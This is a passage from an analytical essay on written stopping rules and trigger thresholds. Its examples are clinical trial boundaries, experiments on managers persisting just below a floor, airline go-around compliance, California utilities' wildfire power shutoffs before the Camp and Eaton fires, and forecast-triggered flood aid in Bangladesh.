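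Operators can plan a whole series of checks as one decision, as trials do, but they should be wary of copying the trials' numbers. Trial boundaries hold false positives to a conventional rate, while the break-even rule weighs false halts against missed ones. In the plant, the better policy causes a false halt on 10% of safe days. The O'Brien-Fleming boundary is also strictest at the start. That suits a claim that a drug works, but it would make a new system hardest to halt when people know least about it. When the heart trial continued with the third drug, the board allowed a 5% chance of wrongly finding harm and only a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding benefit. That drug also proved dangerous, and the trial ended in 1991.

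Even in medicine, not every stopping rule is binding. ICH's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from an international body of drug regulators and companies, calls for boundaries planned in advance if a trial may stop early because a treatment works. If a trial may stop because the treatment looks unlikely to work, it generally recommends rules that researchers can override, because the decision usually needs information beyond the main measure and carrying on does not increase the chance of approving a useless drug. Operators who override a safety trigger have a weaker excuse, because carrying on exposes people to the most harmful error. Tyson, Pedroza and colleagues (2016), in *Stopping guidelines for an effectiveness trial*, also complain that trial protocols often leave stopping guidelines vague or omit them.

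### Behaviour close to the threshold

A well-calculated trigger can still fail if people treat a narrow miss as a near success. Liang's experiments with the emission-valve company show how this might happen. The company had expected its new valve to win about 40% of the market in the first year, but it won 25.25%, and its share was down to 23.75% after the second year. Some of the MBA students had read that the share must be at least 25%, while others were given no minimum. All of them then decided whether to continue.

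The group with a floor continued more often than the group without one (72.6% versus 50.8%), even though the product had just fallen below the floor, so about 27% of that group followed the rule. Continuing was also the worse choice financially, since the case materials put the expected value of staying in the market at about $257,000 and the value of cashing out at about $669,000.

Most of the effect came from people who had not launched the product. Among them, 68.8% continued when there was a floor and 35.5% when there was not. Among those who had made the launch decision, the figures were 76.7% and 66.7%, a gap that could easily be due to chance in groups of 30.

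Liang suspected that moderately bad results might make people persist whether or not they were near a floor, so a second study with 129 students used much worse results. Market share had dropped from 11% to 9.5%, below the 10% floor. This time 60% of students with a floor continued, compared with 42.9% of those without one, but the difference was only marginally significant. Among students who had not launched the product, 56% continued with a floor and 25% without one, a significant difference. Among those who had launched it, the figures were 65% and 60%.

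Liang attributes this to the floor becoming a target. People with several goals tend to concentrate on the one that seems within reach, and they try harder as they get closer to it. The psychologist Clark Hull found in the 1930s that rats run faster as they approach food. A share of 23.75% is far below the planned 40% but only slightly below the 25% floor. The students' ratings fit this account. Among those who had not launched the product, those with a floor rated the results as less bad and the company's objective as more attainable.

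The ratings also fit a simpler explanation. A company that sets a floor of 25% has told its managers that 25% is good enough, so they may reasonably infer that 23.75% is not a disaster. They would then be treating the floor as information about what the company can tolerate, not as a target to strive towards. If so, the company should explain that the floor marks the point where the product is already failing. If the floor has instead become a target, it would help to draw managers' attention back to the original plan.

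Neither study shows that closeness to the floor caused the effect. The product missed the floor by 5% in both studies, and no group saw results far below it. The wording may also have mattered, since students in the second study read that the project should end if its share fell below 10%, while the description of the first study mentions only a minimum. Spelling out the consequence may have helped a little, but most people still continued. The groups were also small.

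These results conflict only partly with the experiment by Boulding and colleagues, in which committing executives to a fixed rule at launch reduced their bias towards continuing. Those executives had launched the product themselves, and the floor made no significant difference among comparable people in Liang's studies. Most of the harm from the floor occurred among newcomers, who had never agreed to it. A rule may also help when results are far below the threshold and hurt when they are just below it, as Liang's account implies. An experiment could test both ideas by varying how far results fall short and whether people accept the rule beforehand.

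Raising the floor would not solve the problem, because a higher floor would have near misses too. But the designer can limit the cost of excusing a near miss by setting the trigger close to the break-even point, where halting and continuing have the same expected cost. Someone who carries on just past that point loses little. At the chemical plant, continuing at a 1.6% chance of danger costs only $0.4 million more on average than halting. The valve company set its floor so far past break-even that staying in the market at 23.75%, one point below the floor, meant giving up more than $400,000 in expected value.

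## Writing criteria that operators will follow

A stopping rule with a sensible threshold and an independent author still changes nothing if people don't follow it. Airline landings are the largest field test of whether people follow such rules. Airlines write down when a crew must break off a landing and train every pilot to do it, and onboard recorders show whether the crew did. By the best-known estimate, crews break off about 3% of the landings they are required to.

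### The stabilised approach

An airliner is on a *stabilised approach* when it is on the right path to the runway, at the right speed and set up for landing, and needs only small corrections. If it arrives too high or too fast, it may run off the end of the runway, and if it arrives too low or too slow, it may hit the ground short of it. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a study for the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, reprints the criteria that the Foundation recommended in 2000. The aircraft must fly no slower than its reference landing speed and no more than 20 knots faster. It must descend at no more than 1,000 feet a minute, with its wheels and flaps set for landing and suitable engine power. On an instrument landing, it must also stay within one "dot", a mark on the cockpit display, of the radio beams that lead to the runway. The crew must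 have finished all briefings and checklists.

The aircraft must meet all these criteria by 1,000 feet above the airport if the pilots are flying on instruments in cloud or poor visibility, and by 500 feet in clear weather. If it fails any of them below that height, the crew must immediately *go around*, which means adding power, climbing away and usually trying again. Each limit is therefore a trigger criterion for a halt, in this case the go-around.

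Blajev and Curtis estimate that 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable and that about 3% of those end in a go-around. At the upper figure, 400 of every 10,000 approaches are unstable, and crews break off about 12 of them and land from the other 388.

The 3% figure is supported by more than one dataset. *Go Around Decision Making*, a set of slides by Curtis, lists 3% from an Airbus study, 4% from cockpit observers and 3% from flight data shared by US airlines. The sources may not all count the same thing, though. Most airline policies require a go-around if the aircraft breaks even one criterion, but an approach counts as unstable in the US data programme only if it breaks more than two. That count leaves out approaches with a single fault, which crews probably break off even less often, so compliance with the rule as written could be below 3%.

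All these figures date from before 2017 and may no longer hold. More recent reports give some indication of the trend but measure other things. *Unstable Approaches during Reduced Operations*, published by the pilots' association ALPA Japan in July 2020, passed on a warning from the airline trade body IATA that unstable approaches had become more common. In *Unstabilised approaches*, the Swiss regulator FOCA recorded no accidents or serious incidents from such approaches in 2024, but found that crews had corrected a third of the approaches rather late. According to AIN's *Go-Arounds Are Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026), the UK Civil Aviation Authority sees a worsening trend in reports and airline data.

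A later study, Ross and Tomko's *Go-Around Noncompliance During Unstabilized Approaches and Landings in Commercial Aviation* (2021), has a much higher figure. They examined 95 US incident reports from 2012 to 2016, and crews had gone around in just under 37% of them. This isn't a compliance rate. Crews file these reports themselves, and they may well be more willing to report an unstable approach if they broke it off.

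### Pilots who landed and pilots who went around

The Foundation commissioned the Presage Group, a consultancy, to find out why crews kept landing. *Why Do We Forgo the Go-Around?* (Smith, Jamieson and Curtis, 2013) describes an online survey that 2,340 pilots from around the world completed in 2012. About two-thirds were captains, and the median flying experience was 10,000 hours. Each pilot described in detail the last time an approach had been unstable at or below the height for the check, including what they had noticed, felt and discussed before the decision.

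In the previous five years, some pilots had always landed from unstable approaches, and others had always gone around. If a pilot had done both, the researchers chose at random which one the pilot would describe. This guards against mistaking differences between cautious and bold pilots for differences between landings and go-arounds. Of the pilots, 57% described a landing and 43% a go-around, but that split results from the study design and does not measure compliance.

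The table compares the pilots whose event the researchers chose at random. Scores run from 1 to 6, and a higher score means more of the quality.

| | Went around | Landed |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the instability risky or unmanageable | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Gut feeling of a threat | 4.30 | 3.29 |
| Anticipated a go-around | 4.11 | 3.29 |
| Confident of flying a go-around well | 5.29 | 5.34 |
| Agreed with the company's go-around policy | 4.29 | 4.24 |
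| Thought afterwards that the decision was wrong | 1.43 | 4.15 |
| In clear weather | 73% | 85% |
| Runway contaminated, for example by water or ice | 12% | 6% |

Pilots who went around and pilots who didn't had similar experience, were similarly tired and were equally confident that they could fly a go-around. They differed mainly in how dangerous the approach seemed to them. Those who went around were also about four times as likely to remember someone in the cockpit prompting it (56% versus 13%).

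Fear of punishment explains very little of why pilots land when the rule calls for a go-around. Only 7% of the pilots who went around and 4% of those who landed said that their company reprimanded people for go-arounds. Both groups expected the company to support a go-around and rated its pressure to land as slight. Airline pilots therefore have a rule that somebody else wrote in a calm moment and a fair amount of protection from blame. Even if these help, they are clearly not enough, since most pilots still land.

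Embarrassment may matter more than formal blame. Pilots who landed worried more about losing face by calling a go-around and felt more pressure from their crew to continue. *Assessing Unstabilized Approaches* (Misra, Albelo and Fraticelli Rivera, 2022), a study of student pilots, cites two explanations from the US Federal Aviation Administration. One is pride, the mistaken belief that going around means admitting failure, which resembles Staw's self-justification. The other is landing expectancy, the belief that conditions are less threatening than they are and that the approach will surely end in a safe landing.

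But these accounts are memories, and the pilots knew how each approach had ended, so someone who landed safely may remember the approach as less alarming than it was. Smith, Jameson and Curtis (2013), in *Inspiring the Decision to Go Around*, found little sign of such rationalisation, because the pilots' accounts of the event matched the reasons they later gave for their decision. However, the same pilots gave both in the same survey, so the two could easily share a distortion. Random assignment does not solve this problem, because it determined which event a pilot described, not what the pilot had done in the cockpit.

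### Limits that pilots do not share

Blajev and Curtis conclude that pilots consider the go-around criteria unrealistic. The best evidence comes from a second experiment within the survey, in which 1,754 pilots imagined an approach in clear weather. The researchers varied the wind, the runway length and how well the brakes would grip, then asked how far the aircraft would have to stray before the pilot would go around, based on personal judgement rather than company policy.

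Many pilots set looser limits than the official ones. More than 80% saw no need to go around if they were 10 knots above the reference speed at 1,000 feet. More than half saw no need at 500 feet, and almost one in five saw none at 50 feet. Pilots were much stricter about the flight path. Between 30% and 40% would have accepted being more than one dot off at 1,000 feet, but only 10% would have at 500 feet.

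Some of this disagreement is smaller than it looks. The Foundation's criteria from 2000 allow 20 extra knots, and an aircraft in clear weather does not have to be stable until 500 feet. So a pilot who would continue at 1,000 feet with 10 extra knots is within the Foundation's rule, though a stricter airline might not allow it. The pilots largely accepted the limits on flight path and rejected those on speed, so they did not reject the criteria as a whole.

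The disagreement may not explain the landings either. In the main survey, pilots who landed agreed with their company's policy about as much as those who went around, and both groups agreed more than they disagreed. They differed in how much deviation from the policy they would tolerate. It seems quite possible to approve of a rule and still regard breaking it as normal.

The official guidance may have encouraged this. In a *circling approach*, a pilot flies towards one runway and then turns to land on another, and the criteria allow the aircraft to finish that turn as low as 300 feet. Blajev and Curtis point out that a pilot could easily conclude from this that it is safe to be off the final path until 300 feet on any approach. An exception written for one situation can weaken the rule in others, especially if nobody explains why the exception is limited to that situation.

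### What managers knew

Compliance also depends on what happens after an unstable landing. Pilots who had made one reported little support or criticism from their companies. Smith and colleagues see this silence as normalization of deviance, because crews can take it to mean that the risk is acceptable.

Presage also surveyed airline managers and used answers from 128 of them, all responsible for go-around policy or for the day-to-day quality of flying. Of these, 68% said they did not know the industry's compliance rate, and 55% did not know their own company's. The 54 who estimated their company's rate gave an average of 34%. The 54 who took figures from their company's flight data reported an average of 44%, with only 14 managers reporting less than 10%.

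Some of these managers may have been right. A couple of airlines said off the record that their compliance was close to 100%, and companies with high compliance may have been more willing to take part. But the answers ranged from 0 to 100%, and the average is hard to reconcile with an industry rate of 3%. Since 91% of the managers worked for companies with a programme to analyse flight data, a lack of recordings was probably not the usual problem.

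Part of the problem was how companies set up the programmes. Many programmes report an approach only if it breaks more than one criterion, and some issue no more than a low-level alert until it breaks three. Pilots must therefore go around for breaking a single criterion, even though their managers have chosen not to have such cases reported. In effect the company has two thresholds, a strict one in the manual and a looser one in the software, and pilots can reasonably infer that only the looser one matters.

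Managers who reported low compliance felt more urgency about it than those who reported higher compliance. But the managers who saw the most risk more often had the power only to recommend changes, and they felt less able to raise the subject with their superiors.

### The case for landing

Pilots who continue an unstable approach have a serious argument, because most such approaches end in an uneventful landing, as the UK regulator acknowledges. FlightGlobal reports the view that the criteria are an excellent guide to precise flying, but that a small deviation doesn't necessarily create enough risk to justify a go-around. A crew that is 2 knots too fast, with a long dry runway ahead and 30 seconds to slow down, might be right to continue.

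A go-around can also be dangerous. Short-haul pilots fly perhaps one or two a year, and long-haul pilots one every two or three years. The crew suddenly has a lot to do close to the ground, sometimes with other aircraft nearby. About one in ten go-around reports describes a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits. Accidents during go-arounds are rarer than accidents during approach and landing, but each one kills more people on average. A joint US government and industry safety team, ALG JSAIT, found that aircraft exceed their limits more often when crews start a go-around anywhere other than the missed approach point, the published place for starting one.

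Full compliance would make go-arounds much more common. Blajev and Curtis describe flight data with about 1,500 go-arounds in almost 500,000 flights, or 29 per 10,000 approaches. If figures from different samples can be combined, crews made about 12 of these 29 because the approach was unstable, and the rest for other reasons, such as an aircraft still on the runway. If crews broke off all 400 unstable approaches in every 10,000, there would be about 417 go-arounds, some 14 times as many. If one go-around in ten had a hazardous outcome, hazardous go-arounds would rise from about 3 to 42 per 10,000 approaches.

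On those figures, going around from every unstable approach would be safer only if more than one unstable landing in ten had an outcome at least as bad. The break-even point is probably lower, because people are more likely to report a go-around that went wrong, and because crews who expect to go around and do so early have fewer problems. In a review of 64 go-arounds from accident and incident reports, crews delayed the decision in 39% of the high-risk cases and 8% of the moderate-risk ones. But Blajev and Curtis leave the comparison of risk between landing and going around to future research, so pilots are told to follow a threshold that nobody has shown to be set correctly.

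The usual argument for compliance is that a go-around could have prevented about half of all airline accidents. This estimate comes from multiplying the 65% of accidents that happen during approach and landing by the 83% of those that going around would have prevented. But Blajev and Curtis also give the 83% as a finding about runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the end or side of the runway. If it applies only to excursions, which make up about a third of accidents, the preventable share drops to about 27%. Following the stabilised approach rule would not prevent all of these, because 52% of landing excursions followed an approach that was stable until the aircraft was about to touch down.

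None of this shows that pilots are good at picking out the harmless cases. If they were, they would go around from dangerous approaches and land from the rest, so the facts of an approach should predict the decision fairly well. Curtis reports that the type of instability predicted the decision correctly in 60% of cases, and weather, runway and air traffic conditions in 61%. That is little better than guessing that every pilot in the survey landed, which would have been right 57% of the time. The pilots' psychological state, as they remembered it, predicted 86%. The survey recorded the physical facts crudely, and pilots did go around more often with wind shear or a slippery runway, but landing from an unstable approach still looks more like a habit than a careful judgment about each case.

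### Changing the limits, the callouts and the follow-up

In 2017 Blajev and Curtis proposed new criteria with three *gates*, or heights at which the crew checks the aircraft. The gates are the same in cloud and in clear weather.

| | Criteria of 2000 | Proposal of 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest speed | 20 knots above reference | 10 knots above reference |
| 1,000 feet | In cloud, go around unless stable | Wheels and flaps should be set |
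| 500 feet | In clear weather, go around unless stable | Aircraft should be fully stable |
| 300 feet | No separate gate | Go around unless stable |

Under the proposal, a crew that misses the target at 1,000 or 500 feet may continue only if it can still meet the next target. From 300 feet down, it must go around immediately if the aircraft is unstable. The proposal tightens the speed limit but gives crews more time to meet it, which is roughly what the pilots in the threshold experiment wanted.

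Blajev and Curtis chose 300 feet by working through a bad case, in which the engines are idling and the aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet a minute, about twice the normal rate. US rules allow the engines up to eight seconds to deliver the power for a climb. In that time the aircraft would lose 1,500 / 60 × 8 = 200 feet, so a crew that goes around at 300 feet would still have 100 feet to spare. Pilots can check this reasoning, which may make the limit easier to respect than one that seems arbitrary.

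Besides triggering early, the old rule is the same for every runway, which also made it easy to ignore. Blajev and Curtis describe a company that requires a go-around if the aircraft hasn't touched down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway. Pilots would accept this on a short, slippery runway, but resent it on a long, dry one. Their solution is to let the crew extend the limit to ten seconds if the runway is long enough and everyone agrees during the briefing before the descent. The rule remains a precommitment because the crew can use its judgement only before the evidence arrives.

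Under many existing procedures, a landing also continues if nobody speaks. A pilot who sees a problem is supposed to speak up, but silence may mean that there is no problem, that the pilot missed it, or that the pilot is afraid to contradict the captain. Blajev and Curtis recommend *active calls*, which the pilot monitoring the instruments makes at every gate on every approach. At 500 feet, the call is either "stabilized" or "not stabilized". If something is wrong, the pilot repeats the call every 50 or 100 feet until the crew fixes the problem or goes around. The pilot flying the plane answers "roger" or "continue" but never "landing", because announcing a landing makes it harder to change plans.

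An active call states a fact, so a junior pilot can make it without criticising anyone. It also gives the job of judging whether the aircraft meets the criteria to someone other than the person who wants to land. Similar calls might work for a courier whose colleague rides in the van and reads out the engine temperature at every junction.

Blajev and Curtis want each airline to know its compliance rate, set a target and contact the crew after every unstable landing, without punishing anyone for the landing or blaming crews for go-arounds. They think automatic alerts may be the most effective single measure, because an alert does not depend on a busy pilot's interpretation.

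The evidence for the whole package is thin. The project's reviewers wanted an operational trial before the Foundation adopted the new criteria, and Blajev and Curtis give no before-and-after results from an airline. The 300-foot gate appeared workable in later simulator tests, but many pilots were uncomfortable with it. The compliance close to 100% at some airlines suggests that human nature doesn't limit compliance to 3%. But those airlines are anonymous, and the project's account doesn't show whether they changed their criteria, their follow-up or only their way of counting.

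Any trial would also have to measure more than the compliance rate, because a looser rule can raise that rate by itself, as in the fleet of vans. Suppose that 300 of the 400 unstable approaches per 10,000 become stable by 300 feet, and that crews still go around 12 times, always from the remaining 100. Compliance rises from 3% to 12%, although every aircraft does what it did before. An airline should therefore also count how many aircraft are still unstable at touchdown. If that number falls and hazardous go-arounds don't increase, the new rule is working.

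## Acting on forecasts before the danger is certain

A pilot can see from the instruments that an approach is unstable, but people who guard against fires and floods usually have only a forecast and must act hours or days before anything has gone wrong. Some have written down in advance what forecast is enough to act on. Power companies in California switch off their lines when the weather could turn a broken wire into a wildfire, and aid agencies pay out money when a river is likely to flood. In some cases people acted early because of the written threshold, but in others it gave them a reason not to act.

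### Criteria for cutting the power

Strong wind breaks power lines, throws branches onto them and spreads any fire their sparks start. California's utilities have legal authority to switch lines off to prevent such fires. *Resolution ESRB-8* (2018), an order from the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), restates that authority and requires utilities to notify the CPUC when they use it. Each utility chooses its own criteria for a shutoff, according to Insurance Journal's *PG&E Decided Not to Cut Power as Winds Raged Before California Wildfire* (2018).

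A shut-off halts part of the utility's business, but its customers bear most of the loss. But the utility may have to pay for a fire. Southern California Edison paid $2.2 billion to settle insurance claims from a single fire in 2018, as Taxin and Weber (2026) report in *Utility's idle transmission tower caused 2025 Eaton fire that killed 19*. Utilities left important lines on before two very deadly fires, even though a company that pays for fires but not for blackouts might be expected to cut the power too often.

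Edison explains its criteria in its *Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Post-Event Report* (2025). They apply to distribution circuits, the lower-voltage lines that serve neighbourhoods. Each circuit in a high-risk area has one threshold for sustained wind and another for gusts, commonly 31 and 46 mph. It also has a threshold on a fire index that runs from 1 to 17 and combines wind speed, the dryness of the air and the moisture in twigs, branches and living plants. Edison generally cuts power to a circuit when the index has reached its threshold and either sustained wind or gusts are about to reach theirs. It also considers the state of the line when setting thresholds, including any faults that patrols find. Insulated wire typically raises the wind thresholds to 40 mph sustained and 58 mph in gusts. An incident commander decides whether to cut power.

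The commander also sees a ratio that compares the harm of a wildfire with the harm of a blackout. For the blackout, Edison counts illness and deaths, hours without power and $250 in losses per customer. For the wildfire, it simulates a day's spread from a point near the line and counts the people, buildings and land in the way. On one circuit with 1,545 customers, the simulated fire threatened 461 buildings, and the wildfire score was 113 times the blackout score. Every circuit that Edison shut off in January 2025 had a ratio above 1, and the company cites this in support of its decisions.

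However, the wildfire score appears to assume that a fire starts. If so, a ratio just above 1 would justify a shut-off only if the live line were almost certain to start one. By the break-even rule, shutting off the circuit with the ratio of 113 makes sense if the chance of the line starting a fire is above about 0.9%, which is a low threshold in a windstorm. A circuit with a ratio of 2 would need a 50% chance.

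During the storms of January 2025, Edison cut power to 363,196 customers, its largest shut-off to date, and often did so before conditions reached its own thresholds. Four of the first five circuits on its alphabetical list were below both wind thresholds when Edison decided to cut them. The company also lowered the fire-index threshold to 11 at times, because other fires had stretched the fire service and the wind had grounded its aircraft. When Edison lost contact with its control system, it cut some circuits below their thresholds, in effect defaulting to a halt when it could not see what was happening.

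Patrols then inspected the lines before Edison switched them back on, and found 72 instances of damage or other hazards. At least nine damaged circuits would have been live if Edison had waited for conditions to reach its thresholds. Edison treats these findings as evidence that its thresholds and its adjustments were both appropriate, but they are much better evidence for the adjustments.

Nobody can point to an accident that did not occur, but such patrols partly solve this problem by finding damage that could have started a fire if the power had been on, such as a broken wire. Not every broken wire starts a fire, though. Edison also argues that a patrol that finds nothing does not prove that a shut-off was unnecessary, since debris may have hit the line and blown away. That is reasonable, but it means that no patrol result can count as evidence against a shut-off, while some can support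 it.

### PG&E before and after the Camp Fire

On 6 November 2018, the northern Californian utility PG&E opened its emergency centre and warned about 70,000 customers that it might cut their power. The next day it narrowed the forecast to 63,000 customers in eight counties, according to Greentech Media's *Why PG&E Didn't Cut the Power to Possibly Prevent California's Deadliest Wildfire*. Its criteria for a shutoff included forecasts of sustained winds above about 25 mph and gusts above about 45 mph, Utility Dive reported.

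The Camp Fire, which began near a PG&E line on the morning of 8 November, destroyed the town of Paradise and killed more than 80 people. PG&E had not cut the power, and The Press Democrat found in *PG&E issues report on why it didn't shut off power* that the company made its final decision not to do so more than six hours after the fire began. According to KTVU's *PG&E tells CPUC winds in Butte Co. didn't warrant pre-fire power shutoff*, the company told the CPUC that by 1 p.m. the wind was dropping and the forecast no longer approached its criteria for a shutoff.

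According to Utility Dive, PG&E's own report also mentioned forecasts of "localized extreme weather" that did meet the thresholds. The company was apparently judging how widespread the danger would be as well as how strong the wind would get, and a rule that requires such a judgement leaves considerable discretion to whoever applies it.

Cutting the power under PG&E's 2018 programme would not have helped, because the programme would have left the line that failed switched on. It excluded all 115-kilovolt lines, and this was a 115-kilovolt transmission line, part of the network that carries power over long distances. BTW Media, summarising the District Attorney's findings, reports that the line would have qualified for a shut-off in that weather if the programme had covered it. The District Attorney found no evidence that the exclusion was reckless or criminally negligent. The exclusion was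 a choice, though, since San Diego's utility did shut down transmission lines in windstorms, according to Claims Journal (2018).

Michael Wara, an energy policy expert at Stanford University, told the same outlet that the threshold for a shut-off has to be lower than the level at which the danger begins. Wind can rise faster than a utility can react, and a forecast can be too low, so a threshold set at the danger level leaves no margin for either.

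In October 2019, PG&E cut power to 738,000 customers. In its *PSPS Wind Update*, the company said its own meteorologists and government forecasters had agreed on the risk. Gusts then exceeded 50 mph in 15 counties and reached 77 mph in one. PG&E reported considerable damage to its lines but no fires. At Edison's figure of $250 per customer, the shut-off would have cost customers about $185 million.

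PG&E had written criteria in both years, so having them cannot explain why it was so much more willing to act in 2019. By then it knew how much harm could follow if it left the power on, and that probably mattered more. Shut-offs didn't prevent every fire that month. After the Kincade fire in Sonoma County, CPUC investigators examined how PG&E had carried out its shut-off and the inspection history of one of its towers.

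The CPUC later penalised PG&E $106 million for breaking its guidelines during that autumn's shut-offs, or $20 million after deducting credits that customers had already received. In June 2021 the CPUC (2021) found that Edison and San Diego's utility had also broken the guidelines. These findings concerned how the utilities had planned and carried out the shut-offs, and did not mean that cutting the power was wrong. They might still worry a manager who is deciding whether to order the next shut-off.

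### The Eaton fire and the threshold for transmission lines

On 7 January 2025, a fire started beneath Edison's transmission towers in Eaton Canyon, near Los Angeles. Edison was shutting off distribution circuits across southern California at the time and had already shut off some near the canyon, but it left the transmission lines on. The fire killed 19 people and destroyed more than 9,000 buildings, many of them in Altadena.

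Edison's chief executive, Steven Powell, explained why the company had not shut off its transmission lines in the Los Angeles Times' *Altadena winds weren't strong enough to warrant Edison shutting off transmission lines* (2025). Transmission lines hang from metal towers and are sturdier than distribution lines, so the company usually considered shutting them off only when winds reached 60 to 80 mph. Powell said Edison's wind readings were lower.

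An Edison weather site in the canyon recorded gusts of 63 mph at 2:20 p.m., 59 mph at about 6 p.m. (shortly before the first report of the fire), and 70 mph at 9:30 p.m. The site is south of the transmission line, and nobody knows how strong the wind was at the tower, up in the hills.

The afternoon gust was therefore within the range that Powell gave. That doesn't prove that Edison broke its rule, because the company only begins to consider a halt in that range and isn't required to make one. Edison sets the thresholds for its distribution circuits to a hundredth of a mile per hour, but its chief executive described the rule for transmission lines as a range 20 mph wide, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the company complies with it.

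After an 18-month investigation, the Los Angeles County Fire Department concluded in August 2026 that electrical arcing on an out-of-service Edison tower had caused the fire (*County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases the Investigative Reports*, 2026). An idle line has no power to cut, so a shut-off could have helped only by removing power from the live lines nearby. According to NBC Bay Area reporter Van Derbeken, authorities suspected before the report came out that the wind had pushed a live line close enough to the idle one to pass on its current. Edison told Taxin and Weber that it was reviewing the report and had already acknowledged a likely link between its equipment and the fire.

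In a letter to the regulator, Southern California Edison (2025) listed four live transmission lines on two other towers close to where the fire began. Edison shut off all four on 12 January and again on 20 January, and no customer lost power, according to its own post-event report. Shutting them off earlier might therefore have caused very little disruption.

But a halt might also have created dangers. In March 2022, a study by California's grid operator found that shutting off a handful of important Edison lines, including some in Eaton Canyon, would shift 900 to 1,000 megawatts. Experts told the Los Angeles Times that such a surge could make the remaining lines overheat, sag and start a fire (*Edison knew before Eaton fire that cutting power risked igniting blaze*, 2025). A $17.3 million upgrade would have reduced the risk, but Edison had not finished it. The company said that neither the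 study nor the delay had influenced its decision. If so, Edison probably kept the lines on because of the wind threshold.

A wind threshold does not take into account the other warning signs that day. Residents phoned Edison and begged it to cut the power. NPR (2025) found from fire department records that firefighters went out to Altadena at least 35 times because wires were down or arcing, including 30 times before 6 p.m. Those 30 electrical faults before nightfall are evidence about the wind in Altadena, and perhaps better evidence than readings from a weather site some distance from the tower. However, the wires were on a different part of the network, and the calls went to a different organisation. State officials had also urged Edison since 2022 to track the weather more often.

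### How a threshold becomes permission to continue

PG&E and Edison both defended themselves by saying that the wind had not met their criteria. If that is right, both companies followed their own rules on days when they should have shut off power but didn't. Excluding a whole class of lines makes compliance even easier than the one-minute rule did for the vans, because the company then has no rule to follow on those lines.

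Operators should stop when a trigger criterion is met, but an unmet criterion doesn't mean that carrying on is safe. People can easily treat it that way, especially afterwards. A written rule protects operators from blame if they stop when it requires them to, and it can protect them just as well if they carry on at 59 mph when the limit is 60. Liang's students made excuses for persisting with a product just below its floor, whereas a utility just short of its limit needs no excuse because it hasn't broken its rule.

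This does not show that the rules made the companies less willing to cut the power. Without criteria, PG&E might never have warned its customers, and both utilities might still have kept their transmission lines on. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a threshold caused a decision or was only used to explain it.

Edison treated its distribution circuits differently in the same storm. The threshold was the latest point at which Edison should cut the power, and commanders could cut it sooner if conditions looked bad enough. Edison now tells customers in a 2026 notice that it may cut high-risk lines before the wind reaches the threshold. Discretion to stop early is much safer than discretion to continue past a limit, and a written rule can allow the first without allowing the second.

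Making operators explain why they did not halt also helps. California requires utilities to file a report whenever they prepare for a shut-off, even if they then decide against it. This requirement made PG&E's decisions in November 2018 public. Such reports record some of the decisions to keep operating, and most industries lack records of this kind. But a utility prepares only for lines that its programme covers, so the most dangerous line might not appear in the report.

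### Money that a flood forecast releases

Aid agencies have traditionally waited for a disaster, assessed the damage and then asked donors for money. Under *anticipatory action*, they agree in advance which forecast will trigger a response, what they will do and who will pay. Nobody has to halt a profitable system, but the agencies still spend scarce money on a disaster that may not happen.

The United Nations made a large-scale attempt to act on forecasts in Bangladesh, where the Jamuna River often floods during the monsoon. The head of UN operations in the country and the agencies endorsed the written plan on 25 June 2020, and the UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator approved it the next day (*Anticipatory Humanitarian Action*, 2020, cover). The plan used two forecasts in succession.

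| Date | Forecast | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 July | More than a 50% chance of a severe flood between 14 and 16 July | The UN's emergency fund released money and agencies prepared |
| 11 July | River at Bahadurabad to cross the government's danger level, given as +0.85 metres | Agencies began handing out aid |

The Centre for Humanitarian Data reports that $5.2 million was released after the first forecast. The fund sent $2.8 million to agencies within four hours, according to Anticipation Hub's *Anticipating the Bangladesh floods in 2020* (2021). Within five days of the second forecast, the World Food Programme (WFP) had sent cash to almost 23,000 households, as described in the Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh*. Each household received 4,500 taka (about $53), enough for roughly two weeks of food. In 2019, WFP's help had arrived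 about 100 days later in the flood response.

The Bangladesh Red Crescent had its own trigger for the same river, a 50% chance of a one-in-ten-year flood lasting at least three days. The forecast met it on 24 June. From 1 to 4 July the organisation gave the same amount of cash to 3,789 households, more than two weeks before the flood peaked, according to Anticipation Hub. It finished paying on the day the UN's first trigger was met, which shows that two reasonable rules for one river can lead to action at quite different times.

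The flood was one of the worst in decades. According to WFP's *Acting Before a Flood to Protect the Most Vulnerable* (2021), an independent evaluation using data from more than 9,000 households found that the cash substantially improved food security and wellbeing and reduced the loss of assets. Gros, Pronti and colleagues (2023), who studied the Red Crescent's payments, caution that robust evaluations of such programmes are still rare.

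The written trigger clearly made early action easier here. The agencies had settled the difficult questions before the forecast came, so on 4 July nobody had to persuade a donor or defend a hunch. The Center for Global Development attributes the speed to both the trigger and money arranged in advance, and their effects can't be separated in this case. Without the money, the agencies would probably still have had to appeal for funds when the trigger was met. An operator could similarly arrange in advance how to cover the losses from a halt.

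Because the flood came, the evaluation could measure only the benefit of a correct activation. If the forecasts are well calibrated, a 50% forecast will be wrong half the time. To limit losses from these errors, the plan has agencies only prepare after the first forecast and hand out aid after the second. If the second forecast had also been wrong, WFP would have given about $1.2 million to very poor households that had not been flooded. Those households could still have bought food with the money, whereas a family gains nothing from an unnecessary blackout. Evidence from aid payments may therefore understate what most operators would lose by acting in vain.

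A trigger of 50% also means missing some floods, just as the 50% trigger for earthquake warnings missed most damaging shaking. Accepting those misses may be sensible if the fund can pay only once a season, since paying out on a false alarm would leave no money for a real flood. An operator who can halt more than once has less reason to wait for such a high probability.

### False alarms and later response

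Low triggers produce many false alarms, which could make people stop responding. The best-known evidence for this comes from tornado warnings in the United States. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) uses a regression model of deaths and injuries from 1986 onwards to compare otherwise similar tornadoes in areas that differ in their false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado follows.

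Tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms had been more common. A one-standard-deviation rise in the false-alarm ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. However, Simmons and Sutter found that missed warnings did about as much harm as false ones, so the harm from more missed tornadoes under a stricter warning threshold would have roughly offset the benefit of fewer false alarms.

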